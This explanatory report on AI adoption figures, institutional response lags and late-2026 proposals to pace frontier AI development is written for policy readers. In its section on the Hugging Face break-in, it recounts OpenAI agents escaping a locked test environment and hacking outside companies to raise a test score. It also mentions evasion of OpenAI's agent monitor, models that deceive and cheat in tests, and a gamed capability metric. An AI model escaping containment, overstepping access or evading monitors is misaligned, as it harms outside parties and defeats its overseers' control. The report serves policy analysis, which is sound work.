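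The wording changed again in October, when an executive order led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). This may have confused some businesses, so the newest figures may not be strictly comparable with those from the summer.

Other sources give much higher figures because they count different things. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of the finance company Ramp's business customers paid for an AI product in September. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes this as more than half of "all businesses", but Ramp's customers are not a random sample. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, which found that 69% of firms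 used AI. The Census figure is lower partly because it counts all firms equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census study, found that 18% of firms used AI last winter, but weighting firms by their number of employees raised this to 32%. Most of the firms that used AI used it in three or fewer business functions.

Surveys of workers give a better idea of how much people use AI. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* tracks how often American employees use it at work. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* estimates the share of work hours they spend using it. People choose a range, such as 15 minutes to an hour a day, and the St. Louis Fed reports the midpoint. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey report by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries to find out whether companies profit from AI.

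| What the figure counts | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses using AI in any function | 17.3% (November 2025) | 25.0% (late 2026) |
| US employees using AI at work at least a few times a year | 45% (August 2025) | 53% (August 2026) |
| US employees using AI at work daily | 10% (August 2025) | 16% (August 2026) |
| US work hours spent using generative AI | 0.5–3.5% (August 2024) | 5.3% (August 2026) |
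| McKinsey respondents whose companies are scaling up AI | 38% (2025) | 44% (2026) |
| McKinsey respondents reporting any gain in operating profit from AI | About 37% (2025) | 37% (2026) |

Daily use of AI at work grew by 60% in a year. That is quick for a workplace technology, but slower than the growth in AI time horizons, which have been increasing about sevenfold a year. If the odds that an American business uses AI keep rising at the rate they did between November 2025 and October 2026, half of businesses will use it by about the end of 2028.

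Short-term changes in these figures can mislead. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the Harvard tracker's share of workers using generative AI was 45.2% in May. In August it was 40.5%, almost the same as the previous November. Growth may have stalled, or one of the surveys may have been unusual. In September 2025, a widely shared chart of Census data appeared to show large companies giving up on AI, but in Willison's update of the chart, the share of large companies using AI rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

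The tracker's August figures imply that people who use generative AI for work spend about five hours of a 40-hour week on it and save about two. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call adoption "widespread but shallow". People use AI in many occupations, but in most of them fewer than half of workers use it, and use varies widely among people who do nearly the same job. Use could therefore grow a lot without further improvement in AI if people copy their colleagues.

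Businesses have not predicted their own use of AI especially well. According to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper summarized by TechInformed, businesses in 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. By late 2025 their forecasts were nearly right, but Lichtenberg reports that use is now 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses predicted six months ago.

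### Profits, jobs and revenue

So far the growth in use has had little effect on profits. Eight in ten of McKinsey's respondents say AI has made them more productive, but the share whose companies have gained any operating profit from it did not change in a year. The share reporting that AI had a significant effect and produced at least 5% of operating profit also stayed at about 6%, which suggests that gains were not growing much at the companies already benefiting. Gallup found that only 14% of employees at organizations with AI strongly agree that it has transformed how work gets done. This is about what one would expect from David's history of electricity.

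Effects on employment are small too. In a Census Bureau survey last winter, 2.3% of businesses said AI had increased their total employment over six months, 2.0% said AI had decreased it, and the rest reported no change. The answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer businesses used AI. Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten executives saw no effect on jobs or productivity over three years.

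The investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count leaves out jobs that companies never advertised and departing workers they didn't replace, but it may include cuts they would have made anyway but blamed on AI. Monthly counts also vary widely. Lichtenberg cites a separate count by the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, in which employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May and only 1,265 in October.

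Young workers may be an exception. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, reports that a Stanford study found employment about 19% lower than expected among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. If companies are hiring fewer beginners instead of dismissing experienced staff, layoff counts will leave out much of the effect.

Many companies expected to cut more jobs than they did. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents thought AI would reduce their workforce within a year, but only about half as many reported in 2026 that it had. This year 39% expect cuts, and this forecast may prove more accurate than the last. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman also expects larger job losses, but not for another year or so.

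AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than any of these measures. The combined revenue of the leading companies grew nearly fivefold in 2025, while the share of American businesses using AI grew by about 40% in the 11 months from November 2025. Consumers and foreign customers explain some of the difference, but existing business customers must also be spending far more. Surveys of how many businesses use AI understate how quickly its use is growing, because a company that replaces a few chatbot subscriptions with hundreds of AI agents still counts as one user.

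But revenue doesn't measure how much customers gain from AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, found that AI developers already account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. It also found that AI's effect on national productivity was still small, and that the recent rise in productivity growth probably had causes that predate generative AI.

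AI's most visible economic effect so far comes from preparing for future use. Goldman estimates that data center construction has added 319,000 building jobs since 2022, relative to the industry's usual trend. US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level. Suppliers and electricity grids have to cope with this demand long before most businesses use AI heavily.

### Fast and slow sectors

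AI use varies widely by industry. More than 60% of computing and publishing businesses use AI, compared with a quarter of all businesses. In Gallup's August survey, 44% of employees in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services used AI daily. In the other seven industries, the figure was between 8% and 17%.

Software shows how quickly AI can be adopted when there are few obstacles. The work is already on a computer, and programmers can test the result and usually undo mistakes. Gallup found that 77% of employees who use AI for coding or automation say it makes them productive, compared with 65% of those who use it for search or research (Kemp, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*). The effects are spreading to companies that sell software. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organizations had decided against buying at least one software product because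 they could build it themselves with AI.

Health care is slightly ahead of the average in AI adoption by the Census measure. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that AI use among health care and social assistance businesses rose from 18.1% to 27.6% in under a year. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about safety implies that health care should adopt AI slowly. These figures don't refute it, because a clinic that uses AI to write letters to insurers counts the same as one that uses it to diagnose patients.

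*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, offers a more direct challenge, citing a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. One co-author, a doctor in the San Francisco Bay Area, finds this believable and describes colleagues typing in a treatment plan and asking whether they have missed anything. They could do this without a hospital committee approving a new system. Doctors still make the decision, so this isn't the kind of automation that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. But if doctors come to rely on the answers, AI could influence a great deal of medical care while official systems remain decades old.

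The same ease of use could make the delay shorter for AI than it was for electrification. Electric motors could not adapt to existing factories, so the factories had to reorganize around them. An AI system that could learn a job from instructions and colleagues, as a new employee does, would require much less reorganization. Today's systems mostly can't do this, so adoption rates in 2026 may not reliably predict how quickly companies would adopt one that could.

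### Harms that need few users

Some harms don't require an industry to adopt anything. One capable person with access to a strong enough model can carry out a cyberattack, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed only $168 of computing to break into the UK's hardest test network. Slow adoption can help the attacker, because every potential target needs the defense. If 95% of hospitals repair a flaw in their software within a week, the attacker can still attack the other 5%.

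The AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive users, not the average ones, determine how fast AI changes the world. It says AI companies, governments and armed forces matter most. AI companies have expert staff, are lightly regulated and can use new models before anyone else. *AI is Not Normal Technology* gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which wrote about 90% of its own code. METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because of AI. This suggests that such use already matters, even though a Census survey would count Anthropic as just one business.

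The evidence on governments is weaker. In a survey that the AI Futures Project cites, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, a step that the *AI 2027* scenario placed in late 2026. But a contract doesn't show how much soldiers use AI or for what.

Hours of use are also a poor measure of influence. In April 2025 critics noticed that President Trump's new tariffs followed a formula much like the one popular chatbots suggested when asked. The government denied that AI had set the tariffs. If an official had used a chatbot, a few minutes of use would have affected world trade without changing the adoption figures.

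Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that better methods developed in a laboratory still have to work outside it. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because companies could not safely test unreliable cars on public roads at a large scale. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay was long because current AI learns inefficiently, which could improve. AI that learns from less experience would need fewer real-world trials, but nobody knows how soon that will happen, and drug trials would still have to wait for patients to get better or worse.

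### What the two sides agreed on

In July 2025, members of both camps spent a two-day workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. That November, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, listed 11 points on which they agreed with three *AI 2027* authors.

The *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology that industries adopt gradually. They defined strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as the best people. They also agreed that AI will not be a normal technology if companies build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. The *AI 2027* team thought companies probably would, while Narayanan and Kapoor thought such a system could emerge only through long experience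 in the real world.

A year later, their shared expectations have held up unevenly.

| Expectation in November 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI could saturate most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | On course; the best score on RE-Bench, one of the benchmarks they named, had passed the human expert level by the end of 2025 |
| Industries adopt AI gradually, and people still do most jobs in early 2029 | Holding so far |
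| Automating parts of AI research speeds up progress, but not dramatically | In doubt, if Anthropic's pace has doubled |
| AI can't independently discover new science by early 2029 | In serious doubt for mathematics |
| Strong AGI probably doesn't arrive before 2029 | Still open, but one side has become less confident |

Claude had human help with the Riemann proof. Mathematics also needs no laboratory, so the expectation may last longer in biology or chemistry. On strong AGI, *AI 2027* barely agreed at the time, with median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. The *AI 2027* forecasts for a fully automated AI researcher have since moved to 2027. That milestone comes before strong AGI, but *AI 2027* expects strong AGI to follow quickly, so there may no longer be agreement on this point.

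Both sides also agreed that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it. The statement, published by Asterisk Magazine, quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier admission that their whole view is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Adoption surveys could not detect secret progress, because an AI company could use a model for months before releasing it to customers.

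### Which risks slow adoption delays

Slow adoption gives institutions time to deal with harms that build up through ordinary use. Mass unemployment would require many employers to reorganize their work, and widespread harm in hospitals or courts would require many of them to hand decisions to unreliable systems. Most of these organizations have barely started. Surveys can give some warning of such harms, although the figures for young workers suggest that national averages may show a problem late.

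Slow adoption gives little protection against people using AI to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, or against AI companies using it to build more powerful AI. The time available to prepare for these risks runs from when a model gains the ability to when someone uses it, and an AI company can start using a new model the day training finishes. A government that waited for AI to appear in the productivity statistics before preparing would probably be too late.

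## How institutions have responded to fast-moving technology

Whether anyone prepares for the faster risks in time depends on how quickly governments, courts and companies can act, and scholars worried about this long before AI. In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn coined the term "cultural lag" for the delay between a change in one part of society, usually a new technology, and the adjustments needed in other parts. The encyclopedia article *Cultural Lag* gives the car as Ogburn's classic example. New cars could travel much faster than earlier vehicles, and road builders took time to adapt. Ogburn also wrote about workers' compensation. American factories were injuring many workers by about 1870, but most states did not pass compensation laws until after 1910.

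*Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of why the idea stayed popular, notes that critics attacked it as subjective. Society lags only if it ought to have adjusted sooner, and people disagree about whether it should have. A factory owner in 1890 probably would not have called compensation laws overdue. People now disagree similarly about whether the lack of an American law on powerful AI models is a delay or a sensible choice.

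In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem with acting early. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, and advised keeping technologies easy to correct even after they come into wide use.

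In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, cites the dilemma to explain the company's past positions. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected AI to become dangerous but did not know what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have missed the most important risks. The company therefore supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make AI developers more open about their safety procedures and serious incidents. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules, and worries that governments' first steps are at least a year behind the technology.

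The law professor Gary Marchant uses the term "pacing problem" for technology moving faster than governance and regulation (ASU News, *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, 2018). *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (Marchant, 2011) argued that law was, if anything, slowing down, because of gridlocked legislatures, rigid regulation and slow courts. As a result, some problems fall under outdated rules and others have no meaningful rules.

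### How far capability moves during a delay

A short formula shows why a delay matters more when technology improves quickly. If a capability doubles every d months and the response lag is L months, then before the response takes hold the capability multiplies by

2^(L/d).

METR estimates that AI time horizons have doubled about every four months for recent models, and every six to seven months across all models since 2019. The table uses doubling times of four and seven months.

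| Response lag | Growth if capability doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 24 months | 64-fold | 11-fold |
| 48 months | 4,096-fold | 116-fold |

Warning shortens the delay before institutions can respond to a new capability. If a response takes 24 months to prepare, 12 months' warning cuts the delay from 24 months to 12. A capability that doubles every four months would then grow 8-fold during the delay instead of 64-fold. Warning time counts only from the day someone starts preparing, so a correct forecast doesn't help if everyone ignores it.

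These figures measure growth in capability, which does not translate directly into danger. If a model's time horizon grows 64-fold, from five hours to 320, it can do tasks that take a person eight working weeks, but it is not necessarily 64 times as likely to cause a disaster. Harm often has a threshold, so even a month's growth could matter a great deal. OpenAI's models, for example, went from never breaking into the UK's hardest test network to always doing so, with no stage in between. Conversely, a model could become 64 times better at writing software and still be no threat to a factory whose machines are not connected to any network. Defenders get better models too. The formula also assumes that growth continues at the same rate throughout the delay, which is a much safer assumption for six months than for four years.

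### Fast and slow responses

Actual delays have ranged from a day to many years.

| Event | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic publishes an attack on the HAWK signature scheme, 28 July 2026 | HAWK's designers withdraw it, 29 July 2026 | 1 day |
| The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010 | US regulators approve trading pauses for single stocks, 10 June 2010 | 5 weeks |
| The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010 | Brokers start reporting to a combined record of trades, June 2020 | 10 years |
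| OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in, 21 July 2026 | METR publishes its investigation, 26 August 2026 | 5 weeks |
| OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in, 21 July 2026 | California sues OpenAI, 16 November 2026 | 4 months |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | EU rules for general-purpose AI models start to apply, August 2025 | 32 months |
| The European Commission proposes the AI Act, April 2021 | The main rules for high-risk AI apply, December 2027 on the Commission's revised timetable | 80 months |

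HAWK's designers needed hardly anyone's agreement to withdraw it. HAWK is a method for signing digital messages so that the recipient can check who sent them. Its designers had submitted it for a US standard that would withstand quantum computers, and experts had spent two years looking for flaws. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one researcher and the model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halved the strength of its keys. The model took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 to use. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so its designers could drop it without disrupting anything, and PostQuantum.com reported that they did so the next day.

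Replacing cryptography that people already use is much harder. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and are keeping the methods secret. They see no immediate threat to the public, but both brought forward their own move to the newer "post-quantum" standards to the first half of 2027. The weaknesses don't affect those standards. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same move.

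The companies and the security agency could respond within days because other people had spent decades preparing for a different threat. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break the most widely used public-key codes. The US standards agency called for replacements in 2016 and published the first finished standards in August 2024. Without those standards, the companies and the security agency would have had nothing to switch to. Organizations still have to find and replace the old codes in a huge number of devices, so the response has only begun. Before December, the US government was aiming to finish most of this work in its own systems by 2035.

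A hurried switch to new encryption standards could also go wrong. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that its models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind these standards (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group.

American regulators responded to the Flash Crash before they knew what had caused it. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American stocks fell by about 9% and regained most of the loss within half an hour. Shares in the consulting company Accenture briefly traded for a cent. Five weeks later the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, approved a rule that paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. The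 commission's joint report with another regulator on the crash came out only at the end of September. The rule didn't depend on knowing the cause, because a pause gives people time to look at prices whatever has gone wrong. But a single mistaken trade could trigger a pause, so from 2013 exchanges replaced the rule with limits that prevent such trades.

The commission also wanted a combined record of all trades so that it could quickly see what had happened in any future crash. Exchanges and brokers had to agree on who would build it, who would pay and how to protect customers' data. Brokers did not start reporting to it until June 2020, and markets had changed a good deal by then.

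The US government has restricted AI models quickly when it already had the legal power to do so. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and OpenAI had to delay its full release and offer it in restricted tiers. Existing powers are useful in an emergency because Congress does not have to pass a new law, but export law is poorly suited to deciding whether a model is safe.

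New laws take much longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with the strictest duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring. The draft had no rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, and lawmakers spent much of 2023 arguing over how to cover models like it. They reached a deal in December 2023, and the law came into force in August 2024. Its requirements were due to apply in stages, and those for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. At a seven-month doubling time, capability would have grown about 24-fold in the 32 months since ChatGPT's release.

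The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of them to December 2027, and those for AI built into already regulated products to August 2028, because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The EU did benefit from taking years to pass the Act, because the 2021 draft did not cover the systems that now cause the most concern. If the EU had passed that draft within a few months, it would have responded early but to the wrong problem, as the Collingridge dilemma predicts.

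Slow institutions can delay benefits as well as protections. Amodei notes that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation, and worries that AI will produce more good candidates than regulators can handle.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, in the most serious AI incident of the year, OpenAI agents escaped from a locked testing environment and broke into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause model training. Five weeks after the disclosure, METR published an independent investigation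 of the agents' behavior.

Improving the safeguards took longer. In October METR published the results of a three-week test of the system that OpenAI had used in July to monitor its own agents. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several ways for an agent to avoid it. When the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI says it now monitors every such run, and every evaluation, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

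The first response did not stop agents from escaping. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox, a sealed-off system meant to contain it. In November California sued OpenAI over the July attack, calling the attack the foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Such cases often take years, so a judgment may concern safeguards and models that OpenAI has replaced by then. The lawsuit could still make other companies more careful in the meantime.

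*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) treats the incident as a reason for urgency. Amodei writes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but that a more capable group of agents with the same tendencies could be able to take over the whole internet in six to 12 months. That is his guess, and other experts may think it too short or too long. If he is right, the pause in training and the new monitoring came soon enough to help, but a law that took as long as the AI Act would come years too late.

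These cases can't show how long institutions take to respond on average. People retell the story of HAWK because its designers acted overnight, and that of the AI Act because it took so long, so anyone collecting examples will find mostly extremes. To calculate a fair average, researchers would have to list hazards as they appeared, before anyone knew how each would end, and include those still waiting for a response. Suppose ten hazards appear at once, and institutions deal with five after one year but still haven't resolved the other five after ten. The average for completed responses would be one year, which leaves out the five hazards that have gone a decade without one.

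These cases suggest that a quick response is easier when one body can decide alone or a replacement is ready. HAWK's designers and the stock market regulator could each decide alone, and the companies that moved to post-quantum cryptography already had a replacement available. The AI Act needed a majority in the European Parliament, agreement among national governments and technical standards that nobody had written.

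### Safety that depends on limited capability

Until an effective response is in place, people may be safe only because AI models can't yet do much harm. METR reached a similar conclusion in its 20 October review of Anthropic's latest risk report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

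METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* similarly found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research.

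Even a careful safety review soon goes out of date when AI models improve quickly. An engineer might correctly pass a weak bridge as safe because no heavy trucks use the road, but somebody would have to strengthen it before the trucks came. Anthropic's models improve every few months, and METR's review came out about three months after the date that Anthropic's claim applied to. At a four-month doubling time, capability grows by nearly 70% in three months, so outside reviews have to be continuous or at least very frequent.

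Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that no AI company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer.

### Proposals to slow AI down

Under the response formula, institutions can reduce how far capability moves before a response by shortening the lag, and AI companies can do so by lengthening the doubling time. In the second half of 2026, many people at those companies argued for lengthening the doubling time.

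On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", as The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories wanted the option of slowing down because each company and country is under pressure not to do so alone. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

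In September Amodei went further and said that companies should slow down. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because nobody could have learned much about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. Today's models do deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks in tests, so researchers can study these problems directly. Amodei believes that an extra year or two spent on this would greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

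1. AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Altman agreed within hours. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but VandeHei and Allen noted in early December that no new law had followed.

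*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then outlined what a law should contain. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a leading model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use. Amodei also wants embedded evaluators, a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build its successors, and some control over the pace of the whole industry.

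VandeHei and Allen give the waiting period as 60 to 90 days. For a rough calculation of its effect, suppose each generation of models doubles capability and takes four months to build with the help of the previous one. If the wait adds its full length to every generation, capability would double about every six months with a 60-day wait and every seven with a 90-day wait. During a 24-month response lag, capability would then grow about 16-fold or 11-fold, respectively, instead of 64-fold. The real slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model while they waited.

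Anthropic already waits 14 days before letting a new model do research aimed at improving later ones. On the same assumptions, this wait would reduce the 64-fold growth only to about 42-fold. The company has also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Amodei still opposes stopping AI development altogether. He thinks stopping is infeasible, would deprive people of great benefits and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

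OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

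### Choosing what to limit

A limit on AI capability needs a number that everyone can measure. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which comes from a model's average loss in predicting text:

perplexity = e^loss.

A loss of 1.94 gives a perplexity of about 7.0, as though the model were choosing among seven equally likely tokens each time. Ten times the computing power would lower this to about 6.4, according to the formula Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022. Perplexity has an advantage over computing power as a measure because it also falls when companies find more efficient methods. A METR employee makes this point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and adds that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from such methods.

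But perplexity measures only the first stage of training. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and explained that they leave out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit on perplexity would therefore miss much of what makes models capable. Kaplan also argued that companies could easily game such a limit, and that it would push them to do more reinforcement learning.

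Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. It uses 19 models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to fit a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its perplexity and release date. At a given perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress occurred without any improvement in perplexity. The 95% confidence interval for that share is wide, from 35% to 75%.

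If this also holds for the leading companies' models, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov says the pattern may not carry over, especially once the limit forced companies to put all their effort into the later stages of training. Halving the speed would still be useful, because a four-month doubling time would become eight months, and capability would grow 8-fold instead of 64-fold during a 24-month lag. A year's warning would give the same improvement.

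Ivanov also gives an extreme example of how a company could cheat. A model that never writes the letter Z gives zero probability to any text that contains one, so its loss and perplexity are infinite, however capable it is. An inspector would notice that trick, but a company might raise a model's perplexity slightly in ways that are harder to spot.

Computing power is easier to check, since it depends on how many chips a company uses and for how long, but a fixed threshold becomes outdated. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports an objection by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, that a draft bill covering models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations would eventually cover much smaller companies than those at the frontier. His worry is reasonable, because if the cost of computing halves every two years, a training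 run at the threshold costs a quarter as much after four years. A regulator could raise the threshold regularly, but better methods also make it possible to build a dangerous model with less computing, and then the threshold should go down instead.

Other measures track the process of AI development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies allocate their computing power. These figures would help an evaluator notice that research was speeding up or oversight was getting worse. They are less suitable as a basis for legal limits, because a company largely decides what counts as research done by AI.

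### Who sets the pace

Sacks's main objection to Amodei's plan is that it amounts to regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that mandatory assessments and audits are fixed costs, which a large company can afford but a business making many small, specialized models cannot. The charge is partly fair, because Anthropic would gain if rules it helped write kept out competitors. But a rule that benefits a company can also be good for everyone else, and lawmakers could exempt small models from most of the costs. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove the safeguards.

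*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather let the courts deal with harm through product liability than set up a system of government approval. It also reports that strict liability rules start in the European Union on 9 December. Under strict liability, an injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. This gives companies a reason to be careful without requiring a regulator to understand every new model. Liability works less well for very large disasters, because a company can't pay more in damages than it is worth.

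Critics of the industry distrust the plan for a different reason. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf asks whether AI companies should be allowed to police themselves at all. Amodei partly agrees. He now says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, because one company breaking ranks would be enough to put the public at risk.

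Congress has not moved quickly. The Democrats will control both houses from January and say that AI regulation will be a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

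### Building resilience

The other way to reduce the damage is to make society better at withstanding AI's effects, however fast the technology moves. Narayanan and Kapoor favor this approach in "AI as Normal Technology." They argue that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands concentrates power and creates single points of failure, and that governments should instead strengthen defenses against hacking, disease and other dangers that exist with or without AI. Such defenses also work against foreign companies and criminals, who would ignore American limits on how fast AI is developed.

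Trading pauses and post-quantum cryptography are examples of this kind of resilience. They avoid much of the Collingridge dilemma because they require little knowledge of what a new technology will do.

Resilience takes time to build, however, and someone has to pay for it before anything has gone wrong. The post-quantum standards took eight years from the call for proposals to publication, and most organizations have yet to adopt them. Slowing AI development would leave more time for this work. After the Hugging Face break-in, Altman said that companies might have to pace AI development "to give ourselves enough time for society to harden" around its new capabilities.

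Hardening society would help less with a model that misbehaves inside the company training it. Better security at Hugging Face might have kept OpenAI's agents out, but it could not have prevented their escape. Only OpenAI, or an evaluator working there, could have noticed in time.
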